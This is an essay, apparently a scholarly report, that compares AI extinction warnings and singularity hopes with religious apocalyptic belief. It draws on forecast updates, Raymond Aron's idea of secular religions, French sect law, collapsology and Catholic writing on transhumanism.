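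Millenarian movements usually have an elect, a chosen group who will survive to enjoy the perfected age. AI leaders sometimes talk as if they were a chosen group of guides. At Davos in 2024, Altman said that companies like his were nervous about the technology but believed "we can manage through it". He was claiming special competence, but that wouldn't protect them, because a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to spare the people who predicted it. The nearest thing to an elect is on the hopeful side, where Kammerer advised his readers to be well liked so that somebody would want to resurrect them.

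### Dates that move

The historian Richard Landes told PBS that apocalyptic beliefs are always wrong and need reinterpretation. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) similarly say that the whole field of AI can be viewed as a millenarian project, because its ultimate goal, a machine with general intelligence equal to ours, always seems to be in the future.

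*AI 2027* gives critics a good example of what looks like a familiar pattern in the history of failed prophecy. By January 2026 its authors had moved their dates back. The Irish Examiner reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The update did not estimate when AI might destroy humanity.

A few months later, however, the forecast dates moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the date by which he thinks there is a 50% chance of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compared forecasts from April 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 for a similar milestone. Three of the scenario's authors had moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, but two of them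 then returned to earlier ones. A group that was only protecting a failed prophecy would have little reason to bring the date forward, because the prophecy could then fail sooner.

Outsiders can also look for the milestone, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Any dispute about whether a company has reached that point would be about budgets and staffing. In a later update, the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. This was the forecasters' assessment of their own predictions, which other people can also check.

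Religious forecasts also have intermediate signs. American evangelicals who follow premillennial Dispensationalism, a popular system of Bible prophecy, watch the news for signs of the end times. Wojcik points out that they treat these signs as markers on a timetable God has already fixed, not as causes of what follows. In *AI 2027*, automated coding is a cause because it speeds up AI research, which produces more capable systems. If automated coding never came, or didn't speed anything up, the forecast would lose its support.

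This test could still fail in two ways. The recent forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if a date passes without incident, the forecasters can say that someone slowed development. The milestones also test only whether AI is becoming more capable. A forecaster could be right about all of them and still be wrong about whether the resulting systems would have goals that conflict with ours.

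### Preventing the apocalypse

Moral urgency is another similarity, since campaigners such as PauseAI want people to act now. But this may also be a big difference from religion, because the campaigners assume that the catastrophe, unlike Judgement Day, can be prevented.

Some believers, such as dispensationalists, think human beings can't stop the coming destruction. Wojcik says dispensationalists often regard trying to stop it as heresy. But he also describes "avertive apocalypticism", in which believers expect imminent destruction but think they can prevent or postpone it. According to the Bayside prophecies, penance and the rosary could hold off a comet. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces the destruction of Nineveh, the people repent, and God spares the city.

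Avertive belief can also easily survive when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. The Aetherius Society, founded by an Englishman who said he received messages from space beings, stores prayers in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and releases them to stop disasters. Its members credit their prayers with ending the Cold War and preventing an earthquake that would have put California under the Pacific. If AI never destroys us, safety campaigners may similarly take the credit.

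They might even be right, depending on how the remedy is supposed to work. Any explanation of how saying the rosary would deflect a comet has to bring in God. It is much easier to explain how not building a dangerous system would stop it from escaping, or how a test might find a fault before release. These remedies may fail, but they act on the supposed cause of the danger.

Wojcik's category includes secular cases, such as Jonathan Schell's 1982 book on nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth*, and Al Gore's film about climate change, in which people try to avert disaster through their own efforts and no divine plan is involved. AI doom belongs with these. But the category also covers the Aetherius Society, and is so broad that belonging to it reveals little about nuclear disarmament, climate science or any other member.

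The belief in an unstoppable future is stronger among the optimists. Kurzweil expects exponential progress to make the singularity inevitable, while people who sign petitions against superintelligence presumably think their petitions might work.

### What close readings of believers found

Cecilia Calheiros, then a doctoral student in sociology and anthropology in Paris, studied the hopes of transhumanists in *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes* (2019). She read manifestos, websites and books, including work by Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and French transhumanists. She doesn't say how many texts she read or how she chose them, so her article can show what some transhumanists hope for but not how common each hope is.

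Calheiros finds that transhumanists talk of "transcendence", by which they mean escaping biological limits. In the more widely shared scenario, people merge with AI and keep an enhanced body. In the more radical one, they upload their minds, which eventually join to form a single divine being. She finds it paradoxical that some transhumanists dream of dissolving into something greater than themselves, since they are strong individualists who want more control over their lives.

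She calls these expectations eschatological but thinks calling transhumanism a religion would be reductive. Transhumanists don't agree that they belong to one, and in her view they don't draw on the spiritual content of other religions. She prefers the sociologist Georg Simmel's idea of "religiosity", a trusting relationship with something higher, such as God, art, one's country or science. Transhumanists place their hope between a "not yet" (immortality) and an "already here" (the latest inventions, which seem to prove that immortality is possible). Christian theologians use the same two phrases about the kingdom of God.

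A year earlier, David Pucheu (2018) also used the word religiosity. *Religiosité transhumaniste* describes transhumanism as a prophetic story with explicitly eschatological elements. This religiosity is secular and directed at the revelations of technology, with man as a demiurge (a maker of worlds) who gradually takes control of his own evolution. Pucheu's subjects are largely American and include Kurzweil, the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler, the L5 Society (which campaigned for space colonies) and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

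Both scholars therefore describe people who want something from technology. In Calheiros's account, general AI is the saviour. Neither scholar studied people who fear extinction, so it would be a mistake to cite either as finding that such people are religious.

Lagerkvist and her colleagues, who work in Sweden and Austria, do include people who fear AI. They studied posts on Twitter/X, books, interviews and press articles. They began with figures prominent in the international press in 2023, such as Altman, Harari, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk, and followed leads back over the previous decade and forward into 2024. They then read the texts closely, using methods from biblical scholarship. They conclude that AI leaders draw on "prophetic memory", a template from the Hebrew Bible that speakers re-enact without intending to or even noticing.

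Some of the parallels are good. Biblical prophets appeared in times of crisis and mixed doom with hope, since a warning implied there was still time to change course. This pattern fits Harari or Yudkowsky better than Geraci's elements do, because it doesn't depend on a desire for a new body.

Other parallels are much weaker. In 2022 Altman said that the language models "we'll see in the coming years" would pose a serious challenge to Google in search. Lagerkvist and her colleagues connect "we'll see" with two Hebrew words for a prophet, both from verbs of seeing. They admit that the phrase may sound commonplace but reply that what matters is who says it. But Altman was answering an interviewer's question about business opportunities, and chief executives routinely answer such questions in the future tense.

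Harari denies being a prophet. Lagerkvist and her colleagues read this denial as biblical too, because Amos said "I am no prophet" before prophesying. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as evidence of prophetic memory, it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence against it.

The way they gathered their material also limits the conclusion. They searched for texts that combined AI with words like "apocalypse" and "end times", and picked passages that showed the rhetoric they wanted to examine. They say they weren't aiming for a comprehensive analysis. Their article shows that one can read some AI leaders this way, but not how often those leaders speak like prophets, or whether they do it more than economists or epidemiologists. It also concedes one large difference, which is that the AI leaders don't claim to speak for a god.

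### What AI debates inherit from Christianity

Thomas Moynihan is a historian of ideas and a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is unlikely to dismiss the danger. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (February 2024), he called it "trite" to point out that talk of superintelligence resembles apocalyptic belief, since many cultures have such beliefs. He saw something more specifically Christian in the conviction that history is the perfecting of mind, that this perfection is inevitable or imminent, and that reaching it may endanger everything human.

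Perfection here means completion, so there can be a perfect murderer or a perfect storm. The Greek word for perfect, *teleios*, is related to words for ending and dying. Neoplatonist philosophers taught that the mind could reach perfection only by annihilating whatever made it a separate individual, and Christian theologians applied the idea to all of history. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly, but the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit were impatient for it and threw off moral rules to become divine. Moynihan sees the same split today between people who want to slow AI down and "accelerationists" who want to speed it up.

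His main modern example is a Frenchman, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who served as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War. Teilhard believed that technological civilisation was building a planetary brain, and he wrote approvingly that its triumph would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

Moynihan also finds a religious precedent for the fear of a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham objected to the idea that God had to act reasonably. They distinguished the orderly way God does act from everything God could do, and the latter was frightening. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between aligned and unaligned AI.

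The parallel is striking, but AI doom may not have inherited the idea from medieval theology. Anyone who imagines an agent with enormous power and unknown aims will worry about what it might do, even if their culture never produced an Ockham. Moynihan doesn't trace a line of readers from medieval theology to AI safety. Calheiros does trace part of such a line for the hopeful side. Kurzweil cites the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who had borrowed from Teilhard, and Kurzweil's own six stages of evolution end, like Teilhard's, with the arrival of something divine. But she notes that Bostrom has disputed Teilhard's influence on transhumanism.

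Moynihan uses a debate between two German philosophers to explain how a secular idea can carry religious assumptions. Karl Löwith claimed in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was Christian eschatology in disguise. Hans Blumenberg replied that progress had its own origins, in people's experience of accumulating knowledge and inventions. But Christianity, he argued, had taught Europeans to expect an answer to questions such as what history is for, and when the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive, people stretched the idea of progress to answer them.

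Moynihan suspects that something similar is happening to the idea of existential risk. His example is the expectation that an aligned superintelligence would find the final, optimal answer to all our problems, which humanity should then lock in and spread across the universe. He thinks this expectation is left over from Christian belief in the millennium. He says he may have overstretched in this way himself at the end of his 2020 book on the history of the idea of extinction.

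He still stands by that book's main argument, that extinction and apocalypse are different ideas. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by giving the good and the wicked what they deserve. After an extinction, the universe carries on with nobody in it to care about right and wrong. Moynihan concludes that the religious echoes are a reason to be vigilant about how people frame the problem, but he calls the risks themselves "very real". The existence of such echoes doesn't settle whether anyone should be less confident in the warnings.

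The comparison comes out differently for the hopes and the warnings, so the table below scores them separately.

| Feature | Singularity hopes | Extinction warnings | Main mismatch in the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | Strong match: the body is a limit to escape | Poor match | The people warning want this world to continue |
| Heavenly new world | Strong match: a virtual paradise | No match | Catastrophe rules out paradise instead of leading to it |
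| Transformed bodies | Strong match: uploaded minds | No match | Nobody survives |
| Imminence | Strong match | Strong match | Forecasters give ranges and probabilities, not a fixed day |
| Totality | Strong match | Strong match | People cause the disaster by building a machine, and no remnant survives |
| Chosen group | Partial match: those whom someone uploads or revives | Partial match: experts as guides | The experts die with everyone else |
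| Revised dates | Partial match: the goal stays in the future | Partial match: *AI 2027* | Dates move both ways, and outsiders can check the milestones |
| Moral urgency | Partial match: many think success is inevitable | Strong match | The remedies act on the supposed cause, without divine help |

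## Where does the French habit of calling doctrines religions come from?

French writers were describing political doctrines, most often communism, as religions long before anyone worried about AI. The writer most closely associated with the habit is Raymond Aron, a liberal sociologist and newspaper columnist who died in 1983. He called such doctrines "secular religions".

### Raymond Aron's secular religions

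Aron was living in Berlin when Hitler came to power in 1933. He reached Britain in June 1940 and edited the London journal *La France libre*, which published his two-part essay on the future of secular religions in 1944. Seitschek (2009) explains in *Raymond Arons Konzept der „politischen Religionen“* that Aron used the term "secular religions" for doctrines that fill the place in people's souls left by a lost faith and promise humanity salvation on earth, in the distant future, through a new social order.

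Aron had Marxism and Nazism in mind, and he didn't think they were the same. Marxism was highly rationalistic and had a "socialist eschatology" that ended in the classless society. Nazism was irrational, and its race theory was only pseudo-science. Aron called it Manichean, meaning that it divided the world into pure good and pure evil. He thought both appealed to people because Christianity had weakened, and millions of people with monotonous jobs in crowded cities had no other spiritual community to join.

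Hopes for a singularity fit this definition better than AI doom does, although Kurzweil expects salvation from technology and Aron's believers expected it from politics.

Aron meant it as an insult when he called a doctrine a religion, though the term need not be one. This was partly because, in Seitschek's account, he regarded religion as a superstition left over from before the Enlightenment that reason could and should overcome. In *L'Opium des intellectuels* (1955), he turned Marx's remark that religion is the opium of the people against the Marxists, and called communism the first successful religion of intellectuals. He saw the party as its church, with dogmas and a chosen few, though he thought its psychology was closer to a sect's. Its members had learned to repeat one official explanation after another, even when the explanations contradicted each other, as they did over Stalin's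 1939 pact with Hitler.

Marxists must have resented the comparison, since they were proud of having seen through religion. But the point about the pact would be just as damaging without it, because people who change their explanation whenever the party does aren't following the evidence.

According to *In search of limits*, an article on Aron and communism, Aron first criticised communism in his 1938 doctoral thesis, in a philosophically powerful critique that did not use the idea of secular religion. The idea appeared in his wartime writings and became central only in 1955. So the most famous French user of the analogy criticised the doctrine before he called it a religion, as the rival account would predict.

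The same article calls secular religion a weakness in the work of a thinker who usually defined his concepts very precisely. Seitschek reports a different objection from the historian Alain Besançon, who agreed that Marxism-Leninism had forms of worship and structures like a church's but rejected the term "secular religion" because the followers of an ideology don't think of it as a religion. Aron himself asked, in a retrospective published after his death, whether his attention to secular religions had made him miss the essential point (Aron 1990).

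Other French writers continued to compare political doctrines to religions. In *Sociologie du communisme* (1949), Jules Monnerot called communism the Islam of the twentieth century because he saw it as both a faith and a conquering power. By 1982, when the sociologist Jean-Pierre Sironneau published *Sécularisation et religions politiques*, academics were also using the comparison in their research. Sironneau looked for the myths and rites that scholars find in religions in Nazism and Soviet communism.

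### German and Italian forerunners

The idea originated outside France. Seitschek traces it to 1924, when the German writer Carl Christian Bry listed communism and fascism among the "disguised religions" and noted how easily their supporters changed sides. In 1932 the novelist Franz Werfel, who came from Prague, called communism and Nazism "substitute religions". Luigi Sturzo, an Italian priest and opponent of Mussolini, wrote in 1938 that Bolshevism, fascism and Nazism were, and had to be, religions. That same year Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher, published *Die politischen Religionen* ("The Political Religions") in Vienna.

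Nobody knows whether Aron, who read German well, had read Voegelin by then. In 1981 Aron denied that their approaches were alike, and Seitschek agrees with him. Voegelin thought religion was part of being human. His account runs from Akhenaten's Egypt to modern states that have shut themselves off from anything beyond this world and put a nation or a race in God's place. According to the historian Hans Maier, Voegelin saw political religion as filling a vacuum, while Aron saw it as a remnant that an unfinished Enlightenment had failed to clear away.

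Voegelin blamed totalitarianism on a lack of religion, whereas Aron saw it as something like an excess. Both could condemn Nazism by calling it a religion. The comparison can serve believers, who can call communism a false religion, as well as rationalists, who can say it is false because it is a religion. French Catholics made the comparison too, and the Catholic journal Communio devoted an issue to "replacement religions", including political messianism.

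An Italian priest and a German-speaking novelist made this comparison in the 1930s, so it doesn't depend on laïcité. It may have flourished in France after the war because France had so many communists. The Communist Party won more than a quarter of the vote in November 1946, and many leading intellectuals sympathised with it. Aron had to wait until 1955 for a chair at the Sorbonne, partly because Marxist professors resisted his appointment. Anyone arguing against communists had good reason to look for a comparison that would embarrass them.

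Laïcité could still have helped the comparison last. After communism declined, writers could still use the vocabulary against other targets, and an insult works better in a country where most readers understand it. The history of the idea can't show how large that effect was.

### From politics to machines

The French line of thought on technology begins with Jacques Ellul, a Protestant thinker who taught law in Bordeaux. In *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), he argued that technology had driven the gods out of the world, and that people who live surrounded by it know that nothing spiritual is left anywhere. But people can't live without the sacred, he said, so they transfer their sense of it to technology, the very thing that destroyed it. Obadia (2024) opens *La technologie, nouvel horizon du sacré ?* with this passage and asks whether Ellul had foreseen something real or was only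 speculating.

Most of the argument depends on the premise that people can't live without the sacred. Anyone who accepts it will expect to find something sacred in every society, and machines are an obvious candidate in a technological one. Without that premise, one can say that machines impress people because they do impressive things. The premise also suits a Christian better than an atheist. As a Christian, Ellul could object to devotion to machines as a kind of idolatry without thinking that religion itself was irrational.

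Ellul returned to the subject in *Les nouveaux possédés* ("The New Demoniacs", 1973), with separate chapters on modern myths and on secular religions, including political ones. The philosopher Pierre Musso extended the argument to economic life in *La Religion industrielle* (2017). He traced the modern company back through the factory to the medieval monastery and argued that the West had made a religion of industry. Lecourt's thesis that techno-prophets and catastrophists share a religious source belongs to the same tradition.

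Ellul and Musso both wrote about faith in technology. Their criticism applies easily to people who expect machines to save us, but it has to be extended to cover people who expect machines to kill us. Obadia, an anthropologist in Lyon, offers one way to extend it when he notes that digital technologies arouse wonder and even fear, and that these feelings come very close to religious ones. That is true of some users, but people also feel wonder and fear when they look at a volcano, and those feelings don't make the danger any less real.

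Obadia also distinguishes "religion and technology" from the "religion of technology". The first covers actual religions that use machines, such as a chatbot that answers questions from Buddhist scripture. The second is a metaphor, in which technology resembles religion in some respect. His example of Anthony Levandowski is hard to place. In 2017 Levandowski, a former Google engineer, set out to found a church of artificial intelligence. According to its manifesto, machines would surpass humans, and our future would depend on collaborating peacefully with them. Levandowski used the word "church" himself, so nobody has to argue that his project resembled a religion. We can learn little from his project about researchers who want to keep such machines from being built or to keep them under control.

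### Why "secte" is a heavier word than "cult"

A French critic who wants to accuse a group of being a cult has to use the word *secte*, which in France also brings to mind the police. The French word *culte* means worship, which the law of 1905 protects.

The habit comes mostly from the case of the Order of the Solar Temple. In December 1995, the burnt bodies of sixteen members, including three children, lay in a circle in a forest in the Vercors mountains. According to Miviludes' *Rapport 2010*, 74 people died in Switzerland, Canada and France between 1994 and 1997, convinced that an apocalypse was imminent. Miviludes is the government body that monitors *dérives sectaires* (sectarian abuses). The government created it in November 2002 and has attached it to the Interior Ministry since 2019, according to La Grande Conversation's *Une leçon du Covid* (2023).

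France enforces the policy through two laws. The About-Picard law of 12 June 2001 made it a crime to exploit a weakness caused by psychological or physical subjection. The law of 10 May 2024 made the subjection itself an offence, along with inciting people to refuse medical care. Miviludes' *Rapport d’activité 2022–2024* counts 4,571 reports and requests for information in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2015.

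The state is supposed to be neutral between beliefs, so Miviludes insists that it acts against harmful conduct, not against beliefs or particular groups. French evangelicals supported the report but warned of a "risk of stigmatisation" for lawful religious practices (Evangelical Focus, *French state report warns of rise in “sectarian aberrations”*, 2025).

Belief and conduct are harder to separate when the belief is about the end of the world. Miviludes' 2010 report warned that apocalyptic movements were more active than ever as 2012 approached, when some people expected the world to end. A member of parliament, Morel-A-L'Huissier (2011), in *Question écrite n° 112182*, asked the interior minister for his view. The ministry replied that the return of apocalyptic talk meant a higher risk of sectarian abuses, and that its services were especially vigilant. In effect, the state treated a prediction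 of the end as a warning sign. This was a reasonable precaution after 74 deaths, but it could also get people into the habit of asking whether a person predicting catastrophe is dangerous before they ask whether the person is right.

No French official body appears to have applied the word *secte* to an AI movement, though an agency that handles thousands of reports a year could have dealt with one without naming it publicly. The nearest candidate is "spiralism", a quasi-religious belief about the consciousness and rights of AI that has grown around chatbots. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that the researcher Adele Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025. But researchers rather than officials named spiralism, and it has little to do with AI doom, since spiralists are concerned with what people owe to AI, not with whether AI will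 kill them.

A report from CIANum, an official French advisory council on AI and digital technology, treats flattering chatbots, emotional attachment and social isolation as problems of mental health, personal autonomy and product design rather than religion.

The sect policy probably explains less about why French critics treat AI doom as a religion than it first seems to. It makes *secte* a serious accusation, but critics writing in French have mostly used words like "myth", "prophet" and "millenarianism". LeCun and Chollet have spoken of cults, but in English. Aron also compared the Communist Party to a sect forty years before the Solar Temple deaths.

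### Collapsology, a parallel case

Before AI doom, France had its own movement that predicted the end of civilisation. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens coined the word "collapsology" in their 2015 book *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How Everything Can Collapse"). They defined it as the multidisciplinary study of the collapse of industrial civilisation and what might follow. It was to rely on reason, intuition and recognised scientific work, but the reliance on intuition made critics suspicious.

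French critics were already calling ecological pessimism a religion before collapsology appeared. Chamel (2024), in *Fin du monde et effondrement de soi*, lists several pamphlets against this pessimism with the accusation in their titles. The essayist Pascal Bruckner wrote *Le Fanatisme de l'apocalypse*, the political scientist Bruno Tertrais *L'Apocalypse n'est pas pour demain* ("The apocalypse is not for tomorrow"), and the economist Jean de Kervasdoué *Les Prêcheurs de l'apocalypse* ("The preachers of the apocalypse"). All three came out before 2015, so they can't have been reactions to collapsology. They were aimed at ecological alarm in general, and the new movement inherited the label.

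Chamel, an anthropologist at the University of Lausanne, says these attacks use "religion" to mean both the opposite of science and reason and an outdated institution that should stay out of public affairs. The first meaning is what one would expect from a secular-rationalist culture, and the second is close to the popular idea of laïcité. This is some of the best evidence that French secularism shapes how people use the analogy. However, Chamel is describing the rhetoric of pamphlets, and he doesn't show that secular convictions led anyone to reject the forecasts.

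One of Chamel's examples comes closer to showing that a French scholar's secular outlook got in the way of his reading. The political scientist Jean Jacob wrote a well-documented study of Ecoropa, a European ecological network with ties to the circles from which collapsology came. Chamel finds Jacob's outlook modernist, "Jacobin" (attached to a strong central state) and suspicious of any kind of spirituality, and he thinks this stopped Jacob from taking the ecologists' ideas seriously. But Chamel admits that he had to infer Jacob's position from accusations and hints, because Jacob never states it openly.

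The pamphlets were part of a literature that set reason against a series of "myths", and some of its writers, including the geochemist and former minister Claude Allègre, counted climate change among them. French writers have therefore used this vocabulary against a well-supported scientific finding as well as against wilder predictions, and a reader who relied on it would have had trouble telling the two apart.

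Other people made the comparison without hostility. Yves Citton and Jacopo Rasmi described belief in collapse as a substitute religion but said they didn't mean to discredit it. In their account, it had prophets, such as the former environment minister Yves Cochet, taboos on meat and flying, composting as a rite, and exponential curves in place of the cross. In Britain, the comparison helped a man who thought his employer had dismissed him over his views on climate change. A judge ruled that his beliefs, though based on science, were strong enough to come under the law that protects religious and philosophical convictions at work.

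Chamel tested the accusation by doing fieldwork from 2012 to 2017 among the networks that produced collapsology. He combined participant observation with interviews and a reading of their texts. He began at the Institut Momentum, a Paris think tank chaired by Cochet. Its contributors included engineers who studied the depletion of oil and minerals. From there he followed his contacts into French-speaking Switzerland. He left open how serious the ecological crisis is, much as a sociologist of religion leaves open whether God exists.

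Chamel started with what he calls a rather naive question, whether ecology could be a new religious movement, and found that he didn't need to answer it. The people he met had a spiritual side. Many took part in "the Work That Reconnects", workshops devised by the American activist Joanna Macy that aim at a kind of inner collapse, so that participants can relate differently to the living world. People often became aware of the ecological crisis during a personal crisis such as burn-out, illness or a separation. But they also drew on established science, and most of them expected industrial modernity to end, not the whole world. Chamel concludes that collapsology has an essential spiritual dimension but that the accusatory label "religion of the apocalypse" doesn't sum it up.

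He can show that belief in collapse and spiritual practice went together among the movement's forerunners, but not how often they go together in France. He had chosen spiritual approaches to ecology as one of his two main themes before he began, so it isn't surprising that he found a good deal of spirituality. He also didn't study the much larger number of people who later bought the books.

Even for the forerunners, tracing a belief to a personal crisis doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone who reads about oil depletion during a divorce may be more receptive to bad news than usual, or may have more time to read, but neither affects how much oil is in the ground.

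### A large audience for collapse

The idea of collapse found a very receptive audience in France, which suggests that secular culture does not make people reject everything that looks like a prophecy of the end. The polling firm Ifop studied attitudes to collapse for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a left-wing think tank, in an online survey from 2 to 15 October 2019. It questioned a representative sample of about 1,000 adults in each of five countries. *La France : patrie de la collapsologie ?* (Cassely and Fourquet, 2020) reports the results.

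| Country | Agree that civilisation as we know it will collapse in the years to come | Expect the collapse within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 71% | 29% |
| France | 65% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 56% | 18% |
| United States | 52% | 19% |
| Germany | 39% | 22% |

Both columns are shares of the whole population. France came second on whether civilisation would collapse and first on whether it would happen soon.

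The question was loose. The pollsters told people that some think civilisation will collapse and asked whether they agreed, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. The question didn't mention a cause or use the word "collapsology". Ifop asked the French respondents who agreed to choose the most likely cause, and 32% chose a gradual worsening of living conditions with no sudden collapse. Only 27% chose global warming and overconsumption, the collapsologists' main subject. That is about 18% of all French adults, compared with the 65% who agreed that civilisation would collapse. Cassely and Fourquet themselves treat the answers as a measure of general pessimism and belief in national decline.

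The differences between countries don't correspond to how secular they are. Italy and Germany are at opposite ends of the table, yet both states collect money for churches through the tax system. Americans are more religious than the French but less inclined to expect collapse. Cassely and Fourquet point to economic and political conditions, which were better in Germany than in France or Italy. Their explanation is also a guess, since the table covers only five countries, but it fits the order of the table better than religion does.

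Within France, the expectation of collapse varied with politics and income. Among supporters of the radical left La France insoumise, 76% expected collapse, as did 74% of supporters of the far-right Rassemblement national, but 39% of supporters of Emmanuel Macron's party did. Half of well-off people expected it, compared with three-quarters of those on modest incomes. Well-off people who are comfortable with the way society works are presumably also more likely to write books against catastrophism, and their confidence may come partly from their circumstances as well as their reasoning.

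Education doesn't clearly separate the two sides. Agreement was highest, at 73%, among people without qualifications, but a separate study of people active in collapse forums on Facebook found that 85% had been through higher education. It also described them as good at handling scientific information and thinking critically, though the study appeared in a magazine that Servigne co-founded, so this praise may not be impartial. Still, an education in French schools and universities evidently didn't stop these people from taking the end of industrial civilisation seriously.

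Parts of the state also took the idea of collapse seriously. *Les récits de l'effondrement*, a report hosted by DREAL Pays de la Loire, a regional branch of the environment ministry, treats collapse narratives as something to learn from. It discusses them in terms of precaution, public anxiety and the role of public authorities, and reprints the Ifop survey as an annex. Miviludes, meanwhile, collects complaints and gives survivalism as an example in one of its reporting categories, so some of those complaints may concern people who expect a collapse.

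The survey counts against the simplest version of the laïcité hypothesis, in which secular people distrust any forecast that resembles an apocalypse, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one. Many of the people who agreed may never have thought of collapse as religious, because they associated it with rising temperatures or their own falling living standards. In that case they never reached the hypothesis's second step, in which noticing a religious form makes a belief less credible. The few who wrote pamphlets about apocalyptic preachers may have been more sensitive to religious form than the public was. The sociologist Cyprien Tasset, whom Chamel quotes, thought the academic critics of collapsology were wasting their time because belief in collapse was a social fact that scolding wouldn't change.

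AI is not among the causes of collapse that Cassely and Fourquet discuss, so their figures don't measure what the French public thought of AI doom in 2019. They do mean that a French explanation has to account for collapsology's appeal. Intellectuals called both collapsology and AI doom religious, but collapsology still attracted sympathetic readers, a television series and a former minister who spoke for it. It was also about dangers that people could connect with their own lives, such as hot summers and fuel prices, and its French and Belgian authors were hostile to big business. The best-known warnings about AI came from California, some of them from people who were selling AI.

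## Do secular French writers use the analogy more than religious ones?

France differs from Italy and Germany in many ways besides secularism. Comparing secular and religious writers within France removes some of those differences, since both groups live under the same law and hear about the same AI companies. If secular conviction leads people to see religion in AI forecasts, religious writers should draw the analogy less often than secular ones, or use it differently.

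Nobody appears to have counted, but religious writers and theology journals make the comparison freely. They mostly apply it to transhumanism and the singularity, and much less to extinction. The journal an article appeared in is a risky guide to its writer's faith, since sociologists publish in Catholic journals and believers publish in secular ones. Whether the argument relies on scripture or doctrine is a safer guide.

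### A Catholic journal asks the question

In June 2019 the Catholic *Revue d'éthique et de théologie morale* devoted a 136-page issue to whether transhumanism is a religion. The issue, *Le transhumanisme : une religion ?*, grew out of a 2018 conference in Lille.

Franck Damour (2019), in *Le transhumanisme est-il soluble dans la religion ?*, surveyed the people who interpret transhumanism religiously, even though the movement calls itself rationalist. They include sociologists, historians of religion, philosophers, theologians and some transhumanists. This mix fits poorly with the laïcité hypothesis, because theologians don't need a secular upbringing to recognise a promise of salvation, and transhumanists who describe their own movement in religious terms presumably don't mean it as an insult. Damour himself examines the analogy, calling these interpretations attempts at "reduction" and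 asking what is at stake in them.

The other contributors disagreed about the answer. Foyer (2019), in *Le transhumanisme*, went furthest, calling transhumanism an emerging religion that borrows from several existing ones. He classed it with Buddhism as a "religious philosophy" that has no personal god but some idea of the divine. His example was the belief that a global superintelligence is inevitable. Calheiros thought that calling transhumanism a religion would be reductive.

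Stanislas Deprez, in *Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?*, tested the gnostic label on two transhumanist ideas that seem to fit it, the rejection of the body and the singularity. He concluded that transhumanism brings religion to mind but is hard to call a gnosis. He suggested "neo-Joachimism" instead, after Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Ancient gnostics wanted to escape the world, while Joachim expected a better age within history, which is closer to what Kurzweil expects from technology. Joachim's scheme is a classic case of millenarianism, so Deprez's term is close to the label Ganascia's publisher used, but it rests on a more careful argument.

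A later article in a theology journal, *Recherches de science religieuse*, also discusses superintelligence. Deprez (2023), in *Intelligence artificielle et transhumanisme*, asks whether progress in software will produce an AI superior to human intelligence, whether it would be beneficial or dangerous, and whether it would be like a new God for humanity. Knowing whether such an AI resembles a god would not tell us whether it is safe, because people could worship a harmless machine or a lethal one.

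Writers in theology journals are expected to look for religion in their subjects, so the 2019 issue can't show that religious writers make the comparison more often than secular ones. It does show that people can make it in detail without any hostility to religion.

### What religious critics do with the comparison

A critic who believes in God can't reasonably argue that transhumanism is false because it is a religion, since the same argument would also apply to Christianity. Religious critics usually object that transhumanism offers the wrong salvation or relies on the wrong power to provide it.

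Capelle-Dumont's theological critique *Le transhumanisme* (2017) ends with a section entitled "Self-creation. Self-revelation. Self-redemption." In Christian teaching, God creates, reveals and redeems, so the heading presents transhumanism as a rival plan of salvation in which people do God's work for themselves.

The Protestant pastor Vincens Hubac (2023) compares transhumanism with the stories of Prometheus and of Adam and Eve to warn against overreaching, but he doesn't call it a religion. In the Greek story, the gods chain Prometheus to a rock and send humanity Pandora, whose box releases problems that limit human power. Hubac reads this as showing that the Greeks thought the dream of omnipotence was dangerous and that absolute power belonged to the gods. A warning of this kind could just as easily support caution about superintelligence.

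Jean-Marc Moschetta, a drone engineer in Toulouse who had written a thesis on the theology of Christ, was more welcoming. In February 2017 he gave a talk on transhumanism and Christian hope at a Dominican convent. Pièces et main d'œuvre, who loathed the talk, quote it at length. Moschetta argued that God had left creation unfinished and meant humans to help complete it, so the hope of going beyond our present limits was a Christian one. But he said that technology alone could not fulfil this hope, and that the future of humanity was "l'homme transfiguré" (transfigured man) rather than augmented man.

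Moschetta also said that transhumanism's "absence of religious reference" was not enough to disqualify it. He argues from Christian premises, yet he sees less religion in the movement than the secular critics do, and feels he has to defend it against the objection that it has too little. If other Christian writers shared his view, that would support the laïcité hypothesis, but Foyer's article in a theology journal is evidence against it.

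### Olivier Rey's two audiences

In May 2019 Olivier Rey spoke in Paris at the Université populaire du judaïsme's study day on transhumanism and the Bible. The organisers called transhumanism a "new gospel" in their programme. In *Le serpenteau transhumaniste* ("The little transhumanist serpent"), Rey (2020) compared transhumanism's promises to the serpent's in Genesis.

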